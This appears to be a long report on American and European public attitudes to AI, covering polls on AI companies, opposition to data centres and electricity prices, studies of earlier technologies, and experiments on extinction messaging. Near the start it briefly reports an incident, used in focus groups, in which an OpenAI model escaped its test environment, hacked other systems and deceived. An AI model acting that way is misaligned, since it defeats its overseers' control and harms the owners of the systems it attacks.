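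Small focus groups from the same summer suggest that reactions to AI executives' warnings vary with politics. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of liberals and conservatives who heard messages about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The researchers changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not fully explain the change.

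Distrust of companies doesn't easily explain why the executives' warnings failed to move conservatives, because Republicans trust companies on AI more than Democrats do in both Gallup's and Pew's surveys. Some conservatives may instead suspect that the warnings are meant to promote government regulation. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called Coxon's message a "pitch" for such regulation. Giving up stock options doesn't remove that suspicion, because a person can sincerely want more regulation at his own expense.

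### Recklessness

Someone who accepts that the warnings are sincere will probably ask, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) does, "Then why are you racing to build it?" Amodei has answered that careful companies should build the most powerful AI before less careful ones do. People who don't accept this answer may well conclude that the builders are reckless. The charge is more serious the more sincere the warnings sound, because a company that knowingly risks everyone's life is more reckless than one that only pretends to.

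Recklessness may therefore be a common complaint, but the polls on trust can't show how common. When people say that a company won't develop AI "responsibly", they may mean that it will cut corners on safety, sell their personal data or lay off its staff. Trippenbach and colleagues asked whether developers had the public's "interests and safety" in mind, so a single answer covers both charges.

Some other answers may reflect worry about recklessness. Anthropic asked people to choose the three measures that would do most to ensure AI benefits humanity. Forty-seven percent chose making AI companies legally liable for harm, and 44 percent chose putting safety ahead of growth. People who choose liability probably think companies would otherwise get away with harming others. But they could be thinking of a chatbot that encourages a suicide as easily as a rogue superintelligence.

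YouGov (2026) found that a majority of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI. Respondents may have thought companies were racing ahead recklessly, but they may also have been thinking of a stock market bubble or of better uses for the money.

People can also blame the government for letting companies be reckless. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, criticized President Trump's opposition to regulation, complaining that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Someone with this view thinks that nobody is supervising AI executives, but doesn't need to think the executives are unusually wicked.

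### Hubris and moral limits

If AI's builders made it safe, it would no longer be fair to call them reckless, but people could still accuse them of hubris, meaning that they attempted something no human should do. The best survey evidence on this comes from Eom and colleagues, who asked people how much they agreed with a series of statements. In the table, "agree" and "disagree" include people who only somewhat agreed or disagreed.

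| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in science and technology will blur the line between human and non-human too much | 64.4% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| It will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| It will allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't | 39.7% | 28.1% | 32.0% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
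| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| It is wrong to create AI, whatever the benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |

Only 29 percent said that humanity should not have the power to create AI. That is much closer to a charge of hubris than the statement that AI will cross boundaries, which 59 percent agreed with, so the larger figure is not strong evidence that the public sees hubris in AI. At least half of those who expect AI to cross boundaries therefore did not say that people shouldn't be able to make it. They may object to particular uses, such as fake videos of real people or weapons that choose their own targets. Each person could have had different boundaries in mind, because the statement didn't specify any.

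Agreement was also easy to get, since people often agree with survey statements, especially vague ones. Twenty-six percent only somewhat agreed with the statement about boundaries, and 66 percent agreed with the much more flattering statement that AI will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". Only 24 percent agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong.

Americans look divided or undecided on whether AI will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. Eom and colleagues call them sceptical because only 39.7 percent agreed, but even fewer disagreed. Control of nature is a standard theme in debates about genetics, and people may find it hard to see how it applies to a chatbot.

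These answers are also not about superintelligence or the people trying to build it. Before the questions, the survey described AI as a technology found in self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces and services that recommend films. Someone who thinks it's fine for humanity to create a film recommender might still think it monstrous to create a mind that surpasses our own. None of the statements mentions AI companies or their executives, so the survey can't show how many people consider them arrogant.

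Engagious found a related moral worry in its focus groups. The message that AI makes people dumber did badly, because participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. Its replacement, that AI is dehumanizing, did much better, slightly more so among liberals. This fits the Wisconsin survey, in which 64 percent thought AI would blur the line between what is human and what isn't. But calling AI "dehumanizing" can be an ordinary complaint about bad service, such as an automated call centre, as well as an objection to trying to build an artificial person.

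There is even less evidence on religious objections. Religious people could object to AI because they think only God should create minds, fear that people will treat a machine as an oracle, or believe that human beings have a dignity a machine can't share. Eom and colleagues didn't ask about any of these beliefs and published no results by religion. The TikTok video calling AI "demonic" shows that someone holds such a view and that other people watch videos expressing it, but not how many agree. The 26.5 percent who think it wrong to create AI whatever the benefits may include many religious believers, or may be mostly secular people who think AI will do more harm than any benefit could justify.

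## Data centres and electricity bills

Fighting a data centre, a building full of computers that run AI and other software, can take months of planning meetings, far more effort than telling a pollster that AI is bad for society. The largest data centres need as much electricity as a city, as well as land and, usually, a lot of water for cooling. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a data centre, and the new board cancelled it, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025). Opposition like this shows that people care enough to act, but it is harder to tell whether they object to AI or to having a data centre nearby.

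### How data centres raise other people's bills

A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills in two main ways. It may need new power lines and substations, and unless the rules make the developer pay for them, the utility spreads the cost over all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, who lives near a proposed site in Wake County, North Carolina, complained that the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). A data centre also competes with other customers for power, which raises the price when supply can't keep pace. But where the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs.

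The effect on prices is clearest in the 13 states and Washington, D.C., where PJM runs the grid. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which power stations promise to be available when demand peaks. It pays every winning station in an area the same price, so a small shortage makes all capacity more expensive. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026). For 2027–28 it was $333, and it would have been higher without a temporary cap.

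PJM's independent monitor calculated that data centres raised the total cost of the 2027–28 capacity auction by 65.5 percent but the amount of capacity bought by only 1 percent. The auction cost $16.4 billion, so it would have cost about $9.9 billion without them. At the lower price per unit, the extra capacity would have added about $0.1 billion. The other $6.4 billion came from the higher price, which customers mostly paid for capacity they would have bought anyway. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, $6.2 billion of the extra cost was for data centres that had not been built yet. If some of them never open, households will have helped to pay for capacity that nobody needed.

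These auctions account for only part of a household's bill. As PJM (2026) points out, some suppliers own power stations or have fixed contracts, which protect them from the auction price. New Jersey's average bills rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute this only partly to the auctions. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) notes that the average American electricity price had already risen 21 percent in the two years before ChatGPT's release, as utilities repaired old grids. In the West, wildfires have added to the cost. So people in PJM's territory have good reason to blame data centres for some of the increase, but in most other places the case is weaker so far.

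### From an even split to three-quarters opposed

The energy news outlet Heatmap has polled registered voters four times with the same question about a data centre near their home. Its latest results appear in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked its own question twice, for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). The table also includes Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and a poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, reported in Axios's *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

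| Poll | Date | Oppose a local data centre | Support one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | 42% | 43% |
| Heatmap | February 2026 | 51% | – |
| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | 71% | about 25% |
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May 2026 | 34% | 38% |
| Heatmap | 15–28 May 2026 | about 70% | – |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 61% | 14% |
| Heatmap | 8–13 August 2026 | 75% | – |

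Lichtenberg wrote that Heatmap, Gallup and the polling firm Echelon Insights all identified February and March 2026 as the months when opinion turned. Gallup first asked the question in March, so its poll can't show a change from earlier months. Heatmap did first find a majority opposed in February, but opposition grew much faster afterwards, by about 19 points in three months, compared with 9 points in the previous six.

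Gallup and Annenberg got very different results in the same month, mainly because 30 percent of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, which is close to Gallup's result. By summer this share had risen to 81 percent. Far more people supported a local data centre in Milltown's poll than in Gallup's or Annenberg's, and a middle option doesn't explain that difference. Milltown advises leading AI companies and recruited respondents from online panels, so its figure is probably the least reliable of these.

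Opposition to data centres now extends beyond people's own neighbourhoods. In February, a Politico poll suggested that data centres weren't unpopular nationally (Bordelon and Miller, 2026, *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*). By October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, according to ABC News. Lichtenberg also cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent worried about rising electricity rates and 64 percent said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

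### Blocked projects and state pauses

The best-known count of local fights over data centres comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They call a project blocked if the authorities refuse permission or the developer withdraws because of local opposition, and delayed if the developer is still seeking approval on a disrupted timetable. *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 blocked or delayed projects in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter.

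Other trackers' estimates of the value of cancelled projects differ by a factor of about two. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports Relae's count of 16 projects, together worth $64 billion, stopped in the third quarter. Local governments refused seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations in the same quarter at about $130 billion. Heatmap thinks even this total is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

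The counts may also overstate the protesters' influence. Data Center Watch itself warns that it is too simple to blame delays on opposition alone, because projects also depend on power, regulation and the market. In Wake County, residents protested and petitioned before the developer withdrew, but the developer blamed changes to the zoning rules. The protests may have contributed to those changes, since councils often change rules because residents complain.

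The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833, then barely grew in the second, reaching 843. Opponents still found support easily online, where one petition against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures, though signing takes little effort and many of the signers may have lived elsewhere.

States have begun to act too. On 14 July, New York became the first to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, according to S&P Global (2026). By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays, and six of those bills had failed. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Texas has also paused permits for large data centres. Lichtenberg reports that its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both moved to pause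 or restrict the industry over the summer. Both had previously welcomed it, so their change of course suggests that they took voters' anger seriously.

### Bills, water, land or AI itself

When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their view in their own words, they mentioned data centres' heavy use of resources more often than higher bills. Half mentioned resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, including higher bills. Most of the remaining objections were to AI itself. Someone who mentions energy may be thinking of the price, the climate or blackouts, so the economic share could be too low.

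Other Gallup results also suggest that bills are not the main motive. Electricity takes up a larger share of a poor household's budget, yet opposition hardly varied with income. Among people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73 percent were opposed, compared with 65 percent of those who didn't. The gap was much larger for the environment. Among people who worried about its quality, 78 percent were opposed, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't.

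Bills may explain more of the recent rise in opposition. In August 2025, 28 percent of Heatmap's respondents blamed new data centres "a lot" for higher electricity prices. By May 2026, more than half did, and the share had roughly doubled in every party. But people who turned against data centres for another reason may have become more willing to blame them for higher bills. People under 35 were the most likely to blame data centres, at 67 percent, and those over 65 were the least likely, at 44 percent. Many young adults share their homes or live with their parents, so the size of their own bills probably doesn't explain the age gap.

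Annenberg's surveys offer the best test of whether data centres are a stand-in for AI. Between spring and summer, opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change too small to be meaningful. Growing hostility to AI therefore can't explain the rise. People's own use of AI also mattered much less than it should have if they were really objecting to the technology:

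| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to affect the country badly | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy users were 25 points less pessimistic about AI than non-users but only 4 points less opposed to a data centre. Many people evidently like using AI but don't want to live next to a data centre. Some of the opposition could still come from people who already disliked AI in the spring and expressed that dislike by opposing nearby projects once they heard about them.

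Axios drew the opposite conclusion from Milltown's poll, in which only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. It described data centres as a stand-in for anger about an AI future that people fear they will have to pay for. But Fortune (2026) reports that 8 percent of all respondents knew of one nearby, the same share as among opponents. Many people may also live near one without knowing it, since the Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data centre. In a shared electricity market, people can also pay for a data centre hundreds of miles away.

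Campaigners tend to find that their own remedy would win people over. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June memo by Global Strategy Group for Climate Power, which wants more clean energy, concludes that voters are receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar power. The right-leaning Rainey Center found that people became more supportive after hearing about President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Both could be right, because people object for different reasons. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, told Rogelberg that Democrats respond more to environmental harm, while Republicans object to secrecy, falling property values, utility rates and changes to a place's character.

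A question about bills or water can't easily capture that last objection. An interviewee named Penney told Heatmap that data centres and nuclear power both arouse a "fear of bigness", and that data centres "represent a loss of control over everyday life". This sense of losing control resembles what some British focus group participants described, and has little to do with machines disobeying their makers. Only part of the opposition to data centres is about who gains and who loses, and hardly any is about extinction. Among online videos hostile to AI, those about energy and data centres drew a smaller share of views than those about existential risk.

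### Whether local opposition slows advanced AI

The protests have not stopped companies from building data centres. According to Data Center Frontier's *Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch* (2026), capacity in the main North American markets grew 33.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, and the amount under construction rose 24.8 percent to a record high. Only 1.4 percent of capacity was vacant, and customers had already leased 80.4 percent of what was under construction, so there is little spare space to make up for a cancelled project.

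Heatmap compares the $260 billion of cancellations it counted with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI this year. The two sums measure different things, so their ratio, between a quarter and a third, is not the share of the boom that has been lost. Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, and might never have built some of the projects anyway.

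A cancelled project can also reappear elsewhere. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona in May 2024 after residents objected, and three months later announced a similar one in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so the original still counts as blocked. In Virginia, another developer came back with a building a third of the size. But moving a project is getting harder because opposition groups now exist in every state except Hawaii, and similar campaigns have appeared in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

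If capacity keeps growing by 33.7 percent a year, permanently losing a tenth of it to opposition would delay the industry by only about four months, and losing a quarter would delay it by about a year. The delays would be longer if opposition also slowed growth, which a wave of state moratoriums could do.

Local opposition would probably have an even smaller effect on the most advanced AI. When data centre space is scarce, its price rises, and the companies that train the largest models can usually outbid other customers. Local opposition may therefore slow a hospital's move to new software more than it slows the development of superintelligence.

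Data centres also face obstacles besides protests. In February, Hiar (2026) reported in *Data center construction delays grow* that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's planned projects to be late because of limited power, scarce equipment and opposition. That month, Clark and Halsey (2026) argued in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that old grids and slow connections were a far greater risk to the boom than local resistance. Most of the year's cancellations came later, so opposition may matter more now.

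Some ways of keeping household bills down would also help companies build data centres. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House in March to protect households from the costs of data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent monitor, told Utility Dive that they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer raises everyone else's price. He thinks the companies would benefit too, because they would get a reliable supply. This could satisfy protesters who care only about bills, but it might also speed up the arrival of superintelligence, which other people fear.

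## What publics asked about earlier technologies

Long before AI, people asked who needed a new technology, who would profit from it and who was in charge. European researchers heard these questions in discussion groups about genetically modified crops, nanotechnology (working with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre) and synthetic biology (designing new organisms and biological parts). The same groups also worried about disasters. By contrast, fear of catastrophe itself drew huge crowds to street protests against nuclear weapons.

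### Who needs it and who gains

For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) brought together 432 people in 55 groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. Except in Germany, recruiters said only that the discussion would be about changes in food. In the first full round of groups, the moderator let people talk about food and farming for half an hour before bringing up genetic modification. Much the same questions came up in all five countries:

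| Subject | What participants asked |
|---|---|
| Need and benefit | Why do we need GM crops? Who will benefit? |
| Having a say | Who decided to develop them? Why did nobody tell us sooner? Why can't we choose whether to eat them? |
| Regulators | Are they strong enough to stand up to large companies? Can they enforce their own rules? |
| Harm | Has anyone seriously assessed the risks? What about long-term effects? How do decision-makers allow for what nobody can know? What is the plan if something goes wrong? Who will answer for it? |

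Five of these twelve questions are about harm, so participants cared about physical danger. But even those five are mostly about whether somebody competent is dealing with that danger.

Participants thought that biotechnology and food companies got the benefits of GM crops while consumers and the environment bore the risks. They contrasted this with medicine, where the patient who takes the risk also stands to gain. Everybody has to eat, including babies and the sick. This complaint is about the unfair distribution of a physical danger, so it would be hard to record in a poll that lists "inequality" and "safety" as separate concerns.

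People asked whether GM food would benefit others who deserved it, such as patients or poor people in developing countries, as well as themselves. Many thought the companies' promise to feed the world was a marketing ploy. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which analyses a November 1999 survey, also found that Europeans accepted medical uses of biotechnology much more readily than GM food. It concluded that people were unwilling to accept the risks where they saw moral problems or no real benefit.

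Marris and colleagues partly decided in advance what to look for. Their initial list of themes included trust in experts, lack of control and untrustworthy behaviour by institutions, and they revised the discussion guide around the themes that seemed important in the early groups. So their study is good evidence that people in several countries readily ask about benefit and control, but weaker evidence that these questions matter more to them than any others.

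A decade later, two British research councils that fund synthetic biology commissioned a similar exercise. TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* describes a series of three workshops held in each of London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and North Wales. The organisers recruited 160 members of the public, and 129 were still attending by the third workshop. After the first workshop, participants talked to friends and read about the subject online, then came back with five central questions. They asked what synthetic biology was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what the scientists would gain, what else it might do, and "How do you know you are right?"

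The organisers had asked what scientists and others in the field should consider, which may be why so many of the questions concern scientists' motives. Participants thought that curiosity and the pressure to publish could blind academic researchers to risks, and one said, "The word 'passion' scares me". They mostly didn't suspect these researchers of greed. Their worry is closer to the charge that AI companies are reckless than to a complaint about who gets the money.

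Participants worried more about money when the discussion turned to industry. They feared that investors would neglect the diseases of poor countries, that the National Health Service couldn't afford new treatments, and that large companies would patent crops and make poor countries dependent on them. They still supported synthetic biology, with conditions. According to BBSRC's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2010), a summary by one of the two research councils, they wanted independent regulation and didn't trust scientists to regulate themselves.

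### Pandora's box and other stories

Catastrophe was more prominent when people discussed nanotechnology. For *Deepening Debate on Nanotechnology*, Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues (2009) ran six groups in Britain and four in Portugal. Each group met for an evening discussion and again for a Saturday workshop. There, participants imagined that aspects of nanotechnology had become reality, chose the most pressing concern and turned it into a performance or presentation for another group. The researchers, whose project was called DEEPEN, concluded that people's responses drew on five old stories:

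- **The rich get richer and the poor get poorer:** the technology makes existing inequality worse.
- **Kept in the dark:** other people make the decisions and don't tell the public what is going on.
- **Opening Pandora's box:** someone meddles with a thing best left alone and releases harms that nobody can put back.
- **Messing with nature:** people overstep a limit they ought to respect.
- **Be careful what you wish for:** getting exactly what you want leads to a disaster you didn't foresee.

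The first two are about unfairness and power, but Pandora's box is close to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. "Be careful what you wish for" resembles another of their worries, that a machine might do exactly what its makers asked, with terrible results. So people were using stories of runaway technology well before anyone warned them about superintelligence.

They were probably thinking of disasters smaller than extinction, though. Davies and colleagues connect Pandora's box with the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

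The method may also have favoured stories of disaster, because a disaster is easier to act out than a patent dispute. The Portuguese groups included people involved in patient organisations and in campaigns on the environment, consumer rights and social justice, so they weren't typical of the public. The five stories are also the researchers' interpretation. A plot as general as "be careful what you wish for" fits almost any worry about a new technology, so it is hard to imagine a discussion that would have counted against it.

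### What officials expected to hear

Many officials and scientists expected the public's objections to be much simpler than they were. Marris and colleagues interviewed people involved in the GM dispute, attended their meetings and read their documents, then listed ten "myths" about the public that kept coming up. These included the beliefs that people opposed GM crops because they didn't understand the science, that they wrongly thought the crops were unnatural, and that they demanded "zero risk".

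People who believed the first myth often cited a 1999 European survey question, which asked whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified tomatoes do. In the survey, 35 percent believed this, 35 percent knew it was false and 30 percent said they didn't know, but Marris and colleagues heard people in the dispute claim that 70 percent of the public believed it.

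Participants knew little about genetics and readily admitted it, but a lesson in genetics wouldn't have answered most of their questions. Someone who knows that all tomatoes contain genes can still ask why a shop sells GM ones without a label. Groups of people with scientific training raised much the same concerns as the others.

Participants assumed that nobody could foresee every effect of a new technology, and they didn't demand zero risk. They objected when officials wouldn't admit this uncertainty. When the moderator presented a typical statement from a regulator, they pointed out that its claim of "no scientific evidence of harm" wasn't the same as evidence of no harm.

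Officials expected the same trouble with later technologies. *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (Marris, 2015) quotes a 2009 document in which one of the research councils behind the synthetic biology workshops warned that "public perceptions and fears" might obstruct research. Marris also cites Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar who found a "nanophobia-phobia" among nanotechnologists. They feared a public phobia of nanotechnology, although the limited data suggested that people rather liked it.

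The polling firm Hart Research Associates tested whether information would reassure people by asking Americans about the risks and benefits of synthetic biology before and after giving them a short description of it. Afterwards, fewer people were undecided, and opinion had become slightly more negative. But when asked to choose in 2013, 61 percent wanted research to move forward and 34 percent wanted to ban it until scientists better understood the risks.

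Marris has sat on advisory bodies for synthetic biology and complained that officials erased her contribution to one of their reports, so she is not a neutral observer. Officials had good reason to fear public opposition, even if they misunderstood it. People mostly asked about need, benefit and control, and their opposition helped bring the GM industry in Europe almost to a halt. The European Union approved no new GM products after April 1998, its environment ministers set up a de facto moratorium in June 1999, and large food retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own brands.

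### Judging the institution as well as the hazard

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science and co-author of the GM study, thinks officials misread the public because they assume people are judging only the technology. In a French news brief, Inf'OGM's *Perceptions publiques des OGM* (2002), he attributed the conflict to how institutions handle these questions.

Wynne argues that it is reasonable for people to judge a technology's danger by their experience with companies and regulators. Safety tests can only check for harms that somebody has thought of, so the danger from any other harms depends on whether the people in charge will notice a problem, admit it and act. Most people can't assess a modified gene, but they have years of that experience.

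Participants in the groups on genetically modified (GM) crops brought up BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had insisted that beef was safe until 1996, when the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Participants thought institutions normally behaved this way and expected the same with GM crops.

On this view, people judge the institution as well as the physical hazard, and the groups often reasoned well about the hazard. They asked whether maize that kills pests would harm other insects, and how soon the pests would become resistant. Regulators' early assessments had left out some of the questions participants raised, and scientists studied them later. Insects have since evolved resistance to some of these crops.

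Marris and colleagues also cite research by the psychologist Paul Slovic, in which laypeople ranked technologies and activities by annual deaths in much the same order as experts. So a smoker who refuses GM food may know which is more likely to kill her and be objecting to something else, such as not having had a choice. But Slovic's finding concerns dangers with a record of deaths, and a technology that doesn't exist yet has no such record.

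Trust in the institutions behind a technology is an unreliable guide to its danger, because an honest regulator can approve something deadly and a greedy company can sell something harmless. If a regulator would call a product safe whether or not it was, its assurance isn't evidence that the product is safe or that it is dangerous. A careless company is more likely to have missed a problem, but how much more dangerous this makes its product depends on technical facts that people can't learn from their distrust of the company.

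Some scientists think this is how people came to overrate the hazards of GM crops. Marris quotes Volker ter Meulen, who chaired a group on synthetic biology for the world's science academies, blaming "exaggerated fears" for excessive regulation. He has a strong case on food safety, since large scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than comparable conventional ones. But participants had also asked whether the crops were necessary and who should have profited, and evidence about safety doesn't settle those questions.

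People who trust an institution can underrate hazards in the same way. Participants in the GM groups described medicines as rigorously tested, closely monitored and prescribed by doctors who explain the risks. Marris and colleagues point out that reality was often worse. French patients had received blood contaminated with HIV, and children had died after treatment with growth hormone taken from human corpses. The researchers suspect that participants knew of such failures and were describing an ideal to show what GM food lacked. Even so, someone who judges AI by its makers could be too relaxed about a dangerous system from a company she likes.

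### The nuclear freeze

People can respond politically to the threat of mass death, as the American nuclear freeze movement showed in the early 1980s. The movement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that year voters backed a freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it. Doctors who supported the cause gave talks about what a single bomb would do to the audience's city.

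Trippenbach and colleagues advise against campaigning on extinction, but in a footnote they acknowledge an apparent counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, changed both opinion and policy, they think. They argue that it did so because people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the destruction of cities in the Second World War. They cite no evidence that these memories explain the film's effect.

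Personal memory can't explain most of the American movement. By 1983, only people in their forties or older could remember the war, and half of all Americans were under about 31. The war had also left the cities of the American mainland intact. Veterans had seen destruction abroad, but most younger supporters knew of it only from their families, schools and films. Memory is a better explanation for Europe, where many older people had lived in bombed cities.

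The timing doesn't fit either. Protest against nuclear weapons was weak in the early 1970s, when memories of the war were fresher, and enormous in 1982. The change was political. Relations with the Soviet Union had collapsed, NATO was preparing to put new missiles in Europe, and members of Ronald Reagan's administration had talked about surviving a nuclear war. Hiroshima probably helped people believe in the danger, since nobody could dismiss the bomb as science fiction, but the danger became urgent only when a new threat appeared.

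Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that governments owned them, so people knew whom to lobby. The demand for a freeze was easy to understand, and people didn't use the weapons in daily life, so supporters had no useful product to give up. Besides fearing catastrophe, the New York demonstrators wanted the government to spend money on human needs instead of weapons, which is a complaint about who gains and who pays.

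Even this movement had trouble turning fear into votes. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea. Reagan opposed the freeze and won 59 percent of the vote in 1984, when polls regularly found that at least 70 percent of Americans favoured it. If voters held roughly the same views as the public, at least 29 percent of them both supported a freeze and voted for Reagan.

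## Experiments that test messages about AI risk

Polls can show that people who fear extinction from AI also want stricter rules, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a warning about extinction would change anyone's mind. Researchers choose at random who reads which message, so later differences between the groups probably come from the message. Most experiments on AI risk measure what people believe afterwards or what they say they would do. A few measure whether people sign a real petition, and the results can be very different.

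### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. If talk of doomsday does distract people, someone who has just read about it should care less about biased software or fake news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting any data.

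In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

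The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines on these ratings. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they made 69 predictions, and three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck alone.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
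| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
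| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. That effect is small, but people saw only five short news items. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also went up. Most of these increases could be due to chance, but the distraction theory predicts decreases.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance. Biased software may have seemed minor to people who had just read about the end of humanity. But the drop didn't recur in the third experiment. That result deserves more weight because the third experiment had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and each of them rated every statement, not just one randomly chosen statement of each kind as in the second. None of the experiments can show what years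 of news coverage would do, because participants read five items once and answered immediately.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by someone who takes extinction risk seriously, welcomed the result but objected to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes had used to announce it. The commentator thought the phrase showed that any bias Hoes had was against the finding. That is a fair point, and it makes the finding more believable.

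*Study Report*, Travis M.'s longer account of Clearer Thinking's survey, provides some independent evidence that one fear about AI does not usually displace another. All 16 concerns in the survey were positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.48 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). So people who worried more about superintelligence also tended to worry more about jobs and deepfakes. This may be partly because some people give high ratings to everything. Still, if one fear usually displaced another, at least some of the correlations should have been negative.

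Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents this as evidence that people worry more about the present. But like the ABC poll's ranking, this finding shows which harms people think are likely, not which they fear most.

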